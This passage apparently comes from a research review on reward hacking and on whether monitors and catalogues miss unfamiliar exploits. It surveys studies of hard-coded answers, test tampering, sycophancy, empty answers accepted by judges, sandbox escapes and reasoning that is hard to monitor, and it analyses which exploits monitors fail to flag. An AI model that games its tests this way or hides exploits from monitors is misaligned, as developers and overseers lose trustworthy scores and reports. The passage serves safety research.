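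Scores can't be used to identify exploits in HCAST, a larger collection of software tasks. Many of its tasks are simply passed or failed and no score can exceed 1, so a successful exploit gets the same score as an honest solution. METR instead had Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the transcripts and look for "cheating or finding 'hacky' and unintended ways to get a high score", and people then reviewed the runs it flagged. This procedure produced the figure of 0.7% for o3's runs on HCAST, though METR warns that "we may have missed some instances". Because the model was prompted to look for things that resemble cheating, an exploit is counted only if the model recognizes it and a human reviewer then does too.

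METR found reward hacking more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench as on HCAST. It suggested that this was because models could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, or because the tasks were harder or the software around the model was different. Detection methods could also explain some of the gap, since METR read every run in the affected RE-Bench groups but only the flagged runs on HCAST.

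METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both found the same two hacks, the monitor found two more, and the check for high scores found one that the monitor had missed. Five cases are too few to show what kind of exploit each method tends to miss. In a separate pilot, OpenAI ran METR's classifier on 2,752 past queries to o3 and shared the 15 that scored highest, plus 10 drawn at random from the rest. The random sample allows a check for hacks that the classifier ranked low, but ten is very few out of more than 2,700.

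A model's stated reasoning helps human reviewers, as well as monitors, recognise hacks. METR's staff found some hacks easy to recognise because the model described its strategy, while others required them to know the task well and read the code closely. A catalogue based on such reviews will tend to favour exploits that models explain in words.

For *EvilGenie*, Gabor and colleagues screened runs with three automatic detectors: held-out tests, a check for edited test files, and a panel of five judge models. A person reviewed every run that any of them flagged. The held-out tests depend least on recognition, because an unfamiliar trick that works only on the visible tests will fail them just as hard-coding does. The check for edited files finds one familiar exploit, and the judges read the final code and label it "reward hacking", "heuristic solution" or "legitimate attempt".

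People reviewed 27 problems. There were too many unflagged solutions to read, so the team spot-checked some and assumed the rest were legitimate. They therefore present their hacking rates as a lower bound. The assumption also affects the judges' scores. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no errors on the unambiguous problems, but their true error rates could be higher, because an exploit that every detector missed and nobody spot-checked would count as a legitimate solution that the judges had correctly left unflagged.

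Gabor and colleagues argue that few illegitimate solutions could pass both the visible and held-out tests and also get past the judges. This is convincing for hard-coded answers, but less so for tricks that generalise to the held-out tests, as three of Claude Code's heuristics did. When the team compared ten models in a common setup, it dropped the held-out tests and relied on a single GPT-5 judge, because judges had worked much better in the earlier comparison. That comparison could count only the exploits that somebody had recognised. Dropping the held-out tests saved effort but removed the detector that depended least on what an exploit looks like.

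### Filing under the nearest heading

Sorting exploits into categories can make them look more familiar, even when every case is kept. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) merges material from eleven public datasets, including TRACE and *Terminal Wrench*, into one format so that researchers can test monitors on all of them. It has 92,761 rows, but 66,760 are multiple-choice items with ready-made answers, not attempts at a task.

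The merged set has six categories: gaming the style of an output, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), gaming an evaluation, exploiting the environment, tampering with the reward, and deception. It has no category for other cases, so TRACE's 54 kinds of hack and the categories of *Terminal Wrench* all had to go into these six. The largest category in *Terminal Wrench*, with 2,243 trajectories, is "hollow implementation", which covers any program that passes the tests without real logic. *RH-Detect* maps it to "hardcoded lookup". Many hollow programs may well contain stored answers, but a program can pass tests without real logic in other ways, and a reader who counts labels will mistake such programs for the most familiar exploit.

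MALT, a dataset of agent runs from METR, has a label for runs that ignore the task's instructions. The mapping changes this label to "test modification", although an agent can ignore instructions without touching a test. Where a MALT run had several labels, Quan and colleagues kept one according to a fixed order, with sabotage first and hard-coding next. They had practical reasons, since monitors need a common scheme and the yes-or-no labels of what counts as a hack come from the original datasets. But the finer labels are a poor basis for estimating how many exploits resemble cheating.

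Merging datasets doesn't cancel their biases if most of them are biased in the same direction. In six of the eleven original datasets, the researchers deliberately prompted or wrote the hacking responses, and two more mix such responses with unprompted ones. In Countdown-Code, one of the three unprompted sources, a program rather than a reader labels the transcripts. It marks a transcript as a hack exactly when a certain check has been removed from the test file. The labels are consistent, but the rule can find only this one trick.

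*RH-Detect* compensates for some of this by recording where each row came from. The record covers how the original researchers obtained the behaviour, who or what verified it and, where the source had one, a written description of the hack. Readers who distrust the six categories can use those descriptions to re-sort the cases.

### What gets published

Victoria Krakovna started her list of hacks by merging several earlier lists, including those by Gwern Branwen, Catherine Olsson and Alex Irpan. It had 30 examples in April 2018, and readers later contributed 20 more through a public form. Krakovna checked which ones met the definition, and estimated that the whole project took her about ten hours. An exploit could reach the list only if someone had noticed it, written it up and thought it worth passing on, so people's choices about which exploits to retell were probably the strongest filter.

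Among exploits that people have noticed, publication may favour strange ones over familiar ones. Krakovna attributed some of the list's popularity to the fun of reading about AI systems that cheat in unexpected ways, and a robot that slides along with its legs hooked together makes a better story than another memorised answer. This matters for any comparison between classical exploits and those of language models. The open form let more people report cases, but it couldn't collect exploits that nobody involved had noticed.

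METR's more recent collection includes any case, not only reward hacking, in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions. It has 44 entries, according to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. Eighteen come from METR's own tests, where staff had found more than 100 cheating solutions and kept those that seemed most interesting in a "quick and ad-hoc review". Another 24 come from public documents, all but three of them from Anthropic's system cards, and companies supplied the last two anonymously. The 18 can't represent the full set of cheating solutions because staff chose them for interest, and the number of entries from Anthropic reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave compared with others.

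METR observes that no agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. But each incident is in the collection because somebody caught it, and an agent that had erased the evidence would be much less likely to appear there. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

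OpenAI's disclosures show how much can depend on that choice. In September 2026 the company published a voluntary framework, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. Forlini's *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", and notes that researchers and journalists had sometimes reported incidents before the company did.

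Several of the six cases aren't clearly reward hacking, such as a model that left itself notes about not being subservient. In one case that comes close, an agent had answered a question by calculation, but its instructions asked for a citation from the web, so it uploaded a file of its own and cited that. OpenAI disclosed that this had happened multiple times since October 2025 but, as Forlini points out, didn't say how often, so readers can't work out how common this exploit is compared with others.

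OpenAI had also left out an incident in which its agents took over a German-language wiki about coding and, according to the researchers who documented it, made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company as saying the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Leaving out cases similar to those already published keeps the range of published cases fairly wide but hides repetition, so a familiar exploit that happens every day and a strange one that happened once can each end up as a single report.

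The new framework makes such omissions less arbitrary, since OpenAI has stated which cases it means to report, but it applies only to behaviour the company has already found. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, reports that the company rated two of them "critical" but discovered them only months after they happened.

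## Whether monitors and people miss unfamiliar exploits

Nobody seems to have measured the recall ratio (recall on familiar exploits divided by recall on unfamiliar ones) in a real training run. But several experiments have measured how well monitors catch different kinds of exploits, and their results put rough limits on the ratio.

### An exploit missing from the monitor's instructions

The most direct test is Kezendirane's exploit with added orders, which Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not flag in any of the first 5 episodes or in 25 more. In the first five, it typically classed the run as an incomplete task. Gemini usually noticed the extra orders. It judged each of the 25 later episodes four times, with two prompts and two versions of the evidence, and mentioned the orders in 82 of its 100 explanations.

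One prompt limited manipulation to the two named actions, so Gemini was following instructions when it didn't flag the extra orders. The other prompt defined manipulation by its effect on the score. Given that prompt and a plain log of the agent's actions, Gemini mentioned the extra orders in all 25 explanations but still flagged nothing. Recognising the exploit required connecting the extra orders to the rise in the completed fraction, which Gemini apparently didn't do.

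With the same prompt and log, Gemini flagged 7 of 25 honest runs in which the agent got two entries wrong and marked everything complete. Those runs had a score gap of 0.5, compared with 0.17 for the exploit. A reviewer checking Gemini's flags would therefore have found seven honest mistakes and no exploits.

Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, was better at detection. Given the plain log, it flagged all 25 exploits and none of the 25 honest runs. But all 25 of its explanations wrongly described the agent as removing required orders from the list. The model seems to have detected a change to the list but misclassified an addition as a removal. When Kezendirane gave it more detailed evidence, it also flagged 15 of the 25 honest runs. A catalogue built from its flags would include the new exploit but list it as an already known trick.

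The study used only one synthetic task, one scripted way of adding orders, and one frontier monitor, which ran with minimal thinking and gave one answer per judgement. Kezendirane didn't test whether a monitor would do better with more thinking or with an instruction to recompute the score without the suspicious action.

It also isn't obvious that this exploit is unfamiliar, since people add finished chores to a to-do list just to cross them off. The test shows only that Gemini missed an exploit that its instructions didn't name. Instructions to monitors usually list tricks people already know, so they will omit most unfamiliar exploits, but also some humanlike ones.

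In another of Kezendirane's studies, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters also tried this exploit, on a version of the task with no script and no encouragement to cheat. In 288 submitted runs, it added unrequested orders, the exploit that Gemini never flagged, 9 times and tried one of the two named exploits 4 times. Only one attempt of each kind raised the score, and the labels don't show whether the model was gaming the task or confused.

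### Exploits that pass for poor engineering

Deshpande and colleagues tested many more kinds of exploit, using their 517 synthetic coding trajectories. Six models judged which trajectories contained a hack. Whenever a model correctly flagged one, Claude Opus 4.5 checked whether the model's description of the hack fitted the right category. Match rates were about 0.6 to 0.95 for mechanical exploits, such as edited tests and code written to recognise particular test inputs. They were 0.0 to 0.4 for exploits that depend more on meaning, such as flooding code with comments to make it look well documented.

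A match rate covers only the hacks that a model has already flagged, so these figures don't measure recall and can't show that the recall ratio is at least 1.5. Suppose a model flags 80 of 100 hacks of some kind and describes 16 of them correctly. Its match rate is 0.2, and its recall is 0.8. Another model might flag 10 of the 100 and describe 9 correctly, which gives a match rate of 0.9 and a recall of 0.1. Low match rates suggest that monitors will misfile exploits, but they don't measure how many exploits the monitors miss.

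The categories also don't correspond to how familiar the exploits are. Tool abuse, for example, has a low match rate, but it includes searching the web for the exact problem and copying the solution, which any teacher would recognise as cheating. The models also had help with the mechanical exploits, because their instructions gave changed tests and hard-coded outputs as examples of reward hacking.

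Deshpande and colleagues read 34 randomly chosen trajectories for each model and found that the models missed reward hacking because they tended to classify degenerate solutions as engineering deficiencies. A degenerate solution is code that works but is badly structured, such as a long chain of if-statements where the task calls for an algorithm. The researchers suspected that their definition of reward hacking was at fault, so they tried a more directed prompt, but the models continued to classify the solutions the same way. Gemini did something similar with the added orders. In both cases, the monitor detected the behaviour but described it as innocent.

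Monitors did better when they could compare trajectories. GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, scored 45% when it read trajectories singly and 63% when it read them in groups. These percentages are averaged F1 scores, which combine the share of hacks a model catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and do the same for the harmless trajectories. The first score is poor and the second is still far from good, since a model that never flagged anything would score about 32% over the whole set of 268 hacks and 249 harmless trajectories.

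Comparing runs should help a monitor catch unfamiliar exploits, because it can detect that one run differs from the others without having a name for the trick. But Deshpande and colleagues tested comparison only on hacks from their own list, and it worked better when most of the runs in a group were harmless. During training, a successful exploit can spread until nearly every run contains it, and then the honest run is the one that differs from the rest.

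Using several monitors may not help much either. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking agreed on 90.9% of the trajectories, so when one of them misses a hack, the other two will often miss it too.

### Uneven recall on exploits that people know well

Quan and colleagues had six models judge 5,021 responses from their merged collection of datasets. The table gives accuracy by category for the four stronger models that judged every dataset, and for GPT-5 Nano, the weakest.

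| Category | Four stronger models | GPT-5 Nano | Examples (at most) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the reward | 98–100% | 58% | 334 |
| Gaming the style of an output | 91–95% | 66% | 2,261 |
| Deception | 90–92% | 90% | 407 |
| Gaming an evaluation | 79–92% | 86% | 1,976 |
| Exploiting the environment | 54–72% | 79% | 43 |

This is weak evidence of recognizability bias. The stronger models did worst on exploiting the environment, which includes altering timeouts and interfering with the program that runs the tests. That category is the most like the simulator quirks of classical reinforcement learning. But it has at most 43 examples, so a model that gets 31 of 43 right (72%) could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 57% to 83%. Accuracy also counts clean responses that a model correctly did not flag, so it isn't recall. GPT-5 Nano shows nearly the opposite pattern.

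Quan and colleagues found that the four stronger models' recall, the share of hacks they caught, was 25 to 28 percentage points lower on the two datasets of long tool-use trajectories than on the others. Those two datasets differ from the rest in length, format, types of hack and the way researchers obtained them, so the drop could have several causes. Whatever the cause, a monitor may miss a trick in a long trajectory that it would catch in a short answer.

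Monitors can also do badly on very familiar exploits, such as tampering with tests. *HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) collected 173,561 coding attempts by a small model, Qwen3-8B, mostly with prompts that encouraged shortcuts. In one setting the agent could edit the tests, and 98% of the shortcuts in the evaluation set did so. In the other it could change only its own code, and it hard-coded answers or added special cases for the visible inputs. The study then used Qwen3-8B as a monitor and measured its AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen shortcut as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest attempt at the same problem. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The monitor scored 0.995 when the tests were locked and only 0.672 when the agent could edit them.

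Jiang and colleagues also trained detectors that read the coding model's internal computations, and tested them on families of exploit left out of their training. The detectors scored 0.99 on left-out families that involve only the solution, but 0.76 to 0.82 on test tampering. Detectors trained on every family had scored 0.96 to 0.98 in the setting where the agent could edit the tests. An exploit left out of training is truly unfamiliar only if it resembles nothing in the training data, and one that does resemble a training example may be easy to catch. For example, a special case for one test input resembles a hard-coded answer.

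Filtering can also remove familiar exploits before a monitor reads them. At first, Jiang and colleagues sent a judge model mainly the attempts that had passed the visible tests or changed the test file. When they went back to the rest, they found 8,413 more shortcut attempts, about a quarter of the final total of 34,273. Most were failed attempts at hard-coding, or emptied test files with no solution. Few are likely to have raised a score, so omitting them would have little effect on a count of successful exploits, but a catalogue of attempted cheating would have missed thousands of ordinary cases.

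### What people catch

There is much less evidence about human readers. Deshpande and colleagues report that people, unlike the models, did well on both the mechanical exploits and those that depend on meaning. This finding is partly circular, because the three software engineers who reviewed the dataset would probably have rejected any trajectory whose hack they couldn't see. Even though the engineers had been told to look for hacks, they did not always agree on whether a trajectory contained one. Their agreement score was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

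In Jiang and colleagues' study, a person checked the labels on 305 coding attempts, with a language model's help in reading the code, and agreed with 97% of them. That is reassuring about the labels, but the person was checking for kinds of shortcut that the researchers had already defined. Neither study measured how many unfamiliar exploits people catch. We therefore don't know whether people tend to miss the kinds of exploit that Gemini missed, and the recall ratio for human reviewers could be higher or lower than for monitors.

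### When the model doesn't explain itself

Monitors often recognise an exploit because the model describes it. When Bercovich and colleagues removed the agents' commentary, the share of exploits that GPT-5.4 caught at a 5% false-alarm rate fell from 82% to 44%. GPT-5.4 caught 62% when the commentary remained but no longer mentioned hacking, so roughly half of the loss came from removing explicit mentions and the other half from removing the rest of the commentary.

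Without the explicit mentions, detection fell most for the exploits closest to legitimate work, such as trivially simple methods that happen to pass and solutions that meet the wording of a specification but not its purpose. Even these drops in AUC were small, at 0.04 and 0.03. Detection also depended on which model had written the exploit. With all commentary removed, GPT-5.4 separated its own exploits from honest runs with an AUC of 0.95, compared with 0.88 for those of Gemini 3.1 Pro.

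The fall from 82% to 44% is hard to generalise for two reasons. The prompt asked the models to look for ways past the verifier, so they probably wrote about hacking more openly than a model that cheats unasked would. The researchers also removed commentary from the exploits but not from the honest runs. Some of the fall may come from this mismatch, since a record without commentary looks different whatever the agent did.

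Other monitors depend less on commentary, or even do better without it. When Quan and colleagues removed the models' reasoning from 800 responses, the AUC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.977 to 0.950, while GPT-5 Nano's stayed at 0.816. In a separate test on about 5,000 responses, removing the reasoning raised the AUC of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. Commentary can also mislead a monitor. Deshpande and colleagues found that monitors sometimes let a hack pass because the agent had disclosed it or because the user had accepted the result.

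A model's commentary should help most with unfamiliar exploits, because it can provide the explanation that the reader lacks. When simulated swimmers reached high speed by twitching, a note such as "small fast movements give free speed here" would have spared people from working out the exploit. A reader who finds hard-coded answers hardly needs such a note. If commentary does help in this way, the recall ratio should be higher without it. Bercovich and colleagues' results fit this idea only loosely, because their categories sort exploits by technique rather than familiarity.

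Models don't always disclose a hack in their reasoning. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, cites Chen and colleagues (2025) among the evidence that models frequently hack without stating their intent when the hack is direct. When a hack takes several steps and a lot of exploration, models often reveal it in their reasoning. Another survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes evidence that reinforcement learning can make models rely more on hints in a prompt without disclosing this proportionally more often. Training may therefore increase exploits faster than it increases disclosure of them.

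Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before release, warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some are weakening faster than AISI anticipated.

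AISI measures how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing down any working. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that earlier models could solve problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes, while GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes. This means that a model could work out a fairly complicated exploit without leaving any text for a monitor to read, though it doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra hides exploits.

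AISI also tested a monitor that saw only the actions of models told to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that the monitor caught nearly all escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Escaping a sandbox on request is different from reward hacking, so the figures can't be applied to it, but they suggest that misbehavior is becoming harder to recognize from actions alone.

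OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will continue to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. It examines how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they control what they write in one, though it calls these imperfect proxies. If so, the 82% that GPT-5.4 achieved with full commentary is a poor guide to future catalogues, and the 44% may be a better one.

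### Near-perfect detection on contest problems

Gabor and colleagues report the best results for monitors, from judges they tested on programming contest problems. On the unambiguous problems, GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no known errors, and GPT-5's only known error was a false alarm. If monitors were this good in general, catalogues would be close to complete and recognizability bias would hardly matter.

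However, the comparison contained only 12 exploits. The hacking rates that Gabor and colleagues report imply that just four of these were on the unambiguous problems, three by Claude Code and one by OpenAI's Codex, and all four were hard-coded answers. A monitor that catches all four could still have a true recall of about 50%. The judges' instructions also listed hard-coding, reading the test files and changing the tests as common patterns.

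Contest problems are easy to monitor because the programs are short and the goal is precise. Gabor and colleagues note that other researchers have had less success with judge models, especially on larger codebases. When they included their ambiguous problems, GPT-5 missed 16.7% of exploits, the same rate METR reported for a monitor in its own tests of GPT-5, on longer and more varied tasks. Both of GPT-5's misses on the contest problems involved a faulty test case, and Gabor and colleagues consider them debatable.

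The judges' instructions included a separate category for heuristic solutions, such as programs that return 0 for every large input, and GPT-5 put about a fifth of Claude Sonnet 4's runs into it. Deshpande and colleagues' monitors had no such category and dismissed degenerate solutions as bad engineering. The two kinds of code aren't the same, but the contrast suggests that a monitor will report even a borderline behaviour if its instructions include a category for it.

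These results are strong evidence that monitors can catch nearly all hard-coded answers in short programs. They are also consistent with recognizability bias, which requires high recall on familiar exploits and low recall on unfamiliar ones, because Gabor and colleagues could measure recall only on familiar exploits.

### The range of recall ratios

Three comparisons give recall figures that we can divide to get a ratio. None of them compares exploits that resemble human cheating with exploits that don't, so each ratio is a proxy for the one we want.

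| Monitor | Easier group | Harder group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 10 of 10 scripted exploits named in its instructions | 0 of 25 it hadn't been told about | about 5 or more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10 of 14 unscripted exploits named in its instructions | 25 of 25 it hadn't been told about | about 0.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82% of exploits with commentary | 44% of the same exploits without it | about 1.9 |

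Gemini's ratio has no upper limit because it caught nothing in the harder group. The lower limit allows for small samples. A monitor that catches 10 out of 10 might have a true recall of only 72%, and one that catches 0 out of 25 might have one as high as 13%, which gives a ratio of 5.5. Gemini caught between 6 and 11 of the 14 exploits that an agent committed without a script, depending on the prompt and the evidence. Even the worst of these results gives a ratio of about 3.

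Quan and colleagues report accuracy rather than recall, so their figures are a weaker stand-in. The ratio of accuracy on reward tampering to accuracy on environment exploits is 1.4 to 1.8 for the four stronger models and 0.7 for GPT-5 Nano. So the ratio looks modest, mostly between 1 and 2, when researchers already have a category for the harder exploits. The only evidence for a large ratio comes from a single invented exploit that the monitor had no category for.

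If 95% of a catalogue's entries look familiar, the odds relation puts the true familiar share at about 96% for a recall ratio of 0.7, 91% for 1.9 and 78% for 5.5. Without an upper limit on the ratio, the true share could be arbitrarily close to zero. These ratios cover only the step at which a monitor reads a trajectory, and any bias in choosing, filing and publishing cases would multiply them further.

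Better monitors won't necessarily bring the ratio down. Gemini and the 8B model read the same 25 episodes and ended up at opposite ends of the range. Gemini was far better at the task itself and at separating known exploits from honest failures, but it missed every new exploit. None of the monitors in the table is as recent as GPT-6 Astra. A stronger model might work out what the extra orders do to the score, or it might write a better explanation of why they are harmless.

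## Exploits that pass as real success or as unexplained gains in reward

When a monitor misses an exploit, the trajectory stays in the developer's records with a high score. A developer who looks at single attempts will count it as a solved task, and one who looks at the average reward over a training run will see it as part of a rise, possibly an unexplained part. Apparent successes and unexplained gains can also come from ordinary bugs and overfitting.

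### Splitting up a gain in reward

Since the score gap is the proxy score minus the true score, a rise in the average proxy score equals the rise in the average true score plus the rise in the average gap. Exploits that somebody has identified account for some of the rise in the gap, and whatever is left over is the remainder:

reward gain = real improvement + known exploits + remainder.

Suppose a developer samples 1,000 attempts at tasks like the median function before training and another 1,000 after it. The share that pass the visible tests rises from 40% to 70%, a gain of 30 points. The average held-out score rises from 38% to 55%, so 17 of those points are real improvement. A monitor detects 80 hard-coded functions in the later sample and none in the earlier one. Each scores 1 on the visible tests and 0 on the held-out tests, so together they account for 8 points of the gain, which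 leaves 5 points unexplained.

Those 5 points could have causes other than 50 undiscovered exploits. An extra 100 functions that lack a rule for lists of even length through an honest mistake would produce the same remainder, since each has a gap of 0.5. If the verifier used to reject some correct answers because of their layout, and training taught the model the expected layout, the proxy score would also rise with no exploit and no change in the true score. Even when exploits cause a remainder, we can't infer their number from its size. Fifty exploits with a gap of 1 add 5 points, but so do 300 with a gap of about 0.17, the gap that the added orders produced in Kezendirane's test.

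A remainder of zero doesn't rule out unrecognised exploits either. An exploit that also works on the held-out tests is counted as real improvement, and one that the model used just as often before training adds nothing to the gain. A developer without held-out tests has to treat the proxy score as the true score, which counts every unrecognised exploit as real improvement and makes the remainder zero by construction.

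### Programs that pass their tests and don't work

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how large programs written by coding agents scored on visible and held-out tests. The benchmark's 30 tasks range from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine those features without adding any requirements. In a database task, for example, the agent might see one test that joins two tables and another that groups rows, while a held-out test does both in a single query.

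Every frontier agent came close to full marks on the visible tests, so those scores hardly distinguish a working program from a broken one. The held-out scores varied widely. The 90th-percentile gap between visible and held-out scores, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Models with better scores on a general knowledge test had smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

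Four of the programs had very different reasons for their gaps:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex's lookup table for compiling C | 97% | 0% | 97 |
| Codex's earlier, genuine C compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| A database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 |
| Claude's C Compiler | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 |

OpenAI's Codex had to write a compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a processor. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that identifies each test program and returns the stored output. This lookup table is an exploit by any definition. Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler earlier in the same run, but the search procedure managing the run compares candidates by their visible scores,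 so it chose the lookup table.

The database has a gap two-thirds as large but probably contains no exploit. Its routines didn't share information about columns, so queries that combined features failed. Removing a routine would lower the visible score, but it would also remove working code. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues say the agent wasn't deliberately hacking here, although their definition treats every positive gap as gaming of the visible tests. When they sorted the programs by cause, they found few deliberate exploits and many more programs with unconnected features or missed edge cases.

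Claude's C Compiler comes from a separate project, in which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 186,000 lines of code under continuous human supervision. The developers checked it against a standard suite of more than 900 C programs, which tests whether valid programs run correctly. The compiler passes the whole suite, but it lacks checks that the suite doesn't test for, so it accepts invalid programs, such as one that gives three arguments to a function that takes two.

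Many of these gaps may be exploits after all, if the agents skipped the difficult part of the work because only the easy part earned a reward. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues tested something close to this by adding combinations of features to the visible tests. The gap on a database task fell from 35 points to 9, as this explanation predicts, but the result is rough because the task has only 11 held-out tests, each worth 9 points. The gap rose by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks, so some agents probably couldn't do the work.

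The more important weakness here is that the sorting by cause relies on the researchers' judgment of what went wrong in representative programs. The one deliberate exploit they describe in detail is hard-coding, which is the most familiar kind. They could easily have mistaken a stranger exploit for an unconnected feature or a missed edge case, just as the monitors that Deshpande and colleagues tested dismissed degenerate solutions as poor engineering. SpecBench is good evidence that passing tests can be very misleading on long tasks, but it provides little evidence of how many of the misleading programs contain unfamiliar exploits.

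Score gaps can mislead even when researchers have planted the exploits themselves. *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, which EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built to study how hacking develops. Each submission gets one score from a verifier with a known flaw and another from a secure verifier, and the team measured hacking by the difference. The difference grew slowly during training, and many of the apparent hacks were honest but buggy programs that passed incomplete tests. EleutherAI reports fewer of these false alarms in later versions of the dataset. In ordinary training nobody knows in advance where the loopholes are, so telling bugs from exploits will be harder.

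Held-out tests also miss exploits that produce working code. Rogero describes an audit in which Cursor, the code editor company, examined 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software problems. An auditor model judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved a known solution rather than working one out. A copied patch may work and pass every held-out test, but if the benchmark was meant to measure whether the model can repair software, most of the successes were false.

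Copying is among the most familiar exploits, but these cases still counted as successes until an auditor examined them. Finding many false successes therefore wouldn't by itself mean that many exploits are unfamiliar.

### Gains that developers explained late

Odd behaviours that developers later traced to a reward give a better idea of what an unfamiliar exploit looks like. For example, ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins came from the reward for its "Nerdy" personality, which users could select.

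The habit of mentioning goblins first became clear in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked colleagues to include them in a check of verbal tics. The word "goblin" had become 175% more common and "gremlin" 52%, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming at the time. It found the connection to ChatGPT's Nerdy personality only some months later, after a bigger rise with GPT-5.4. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI retired it in March 2026, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and it had the habit too.

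The goblins are arguably an exploit by effect within the Nerdy personality, but not outside it. The reward applied only to Nerdy answers, yet creature words increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. Goblins in these ordinary answers were a side effect of training on other answers, so someone who checked only ordinary answers would have found no effect on the reward.

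OpenAI caught GPT-4o's flattery much faster. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Before the launch, some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off. But offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so OpenAI released it. It completed the rollout on a Friday, concluded by Sunday that the model was misbehaving, and started a full rollback on Monday.

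This is probably an exploit by effect, because the ratings could reward agreement that didn't help the user. The evidence isn't conclusive. OpenAI's early assessment is that several changes together weakened its main reward signal, and the company doesn't report a comparison with the ratings removed. Flattery is a very familiar way to win approval, and OpenAI had already discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but its launch process had no specific test for it. The company took the favourable results for real improvement, so it saw no unexplained gain to investigate.

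GPT-5.1's use of its browser as a calculator is harder to classify. Williams and colleagues don't identify the reward that produced it, so their account doesn't allow a test of effect. The behaviour reached users when GPT-5.1 was released. Williams and colleagues later found that an automated audit of simulated conversations would have caught it before release. They consider this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour.

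The trick was hard to predict even after it had a name. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would use it in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about three times the rate for GPT-5.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product.

The same team audited about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 and found no new type of misbehaviour. They concluded that no new type occurs more than about 3 times in 100,000 responses, but this assumes that the audit finds every new type with at least ten examples in the sample. Gemini flagged none of 25 episodes with added orders, which suggests that this assumption can be badly wrong, although OpenAI used a different model and could read the full reasoning.

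The clearest example of an unfamiliar exploit is the model that submitted the word "Solution" instead of an actual solution. A judge model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, set its reward, and the judge's verdicts alone would have looked like success. Zhao, Liu and colleagues noticed the problem when the training run collapsed. As the answers got shorter, a measure of how far the model had drifted from its starting point rose sharply.

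The researchers then tried ten empty answers, including a single colon, on a range of judges. On a set of questions from many subjects, the judge from the training run accepted them 51.4% of the time on average, GPT-4o 10.4% and Claude 4 0.7%. Replacing the judge can remove nearly all of the reward, so the empty answers are an exploit by effect. The team also trained a judge on 20,000 opening sentences marked as wrong answers, and it accepted almost none of the ten. They could write those training examples only because they already knew the trick.

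AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, exploited scoring programs that professional mathematicians had set up. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied it to 67 problems. In AlphaEvolve, a language model rewrites programs, a scoring program rates what they produce, and the higher-scoring programs become the starting point for the next round. In the mode the team used most for finding constructions, each program gets a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to find the best mathematical object it can. As with GenProg, selection acts on the programs and doesn't retrain the model that rewrites them.

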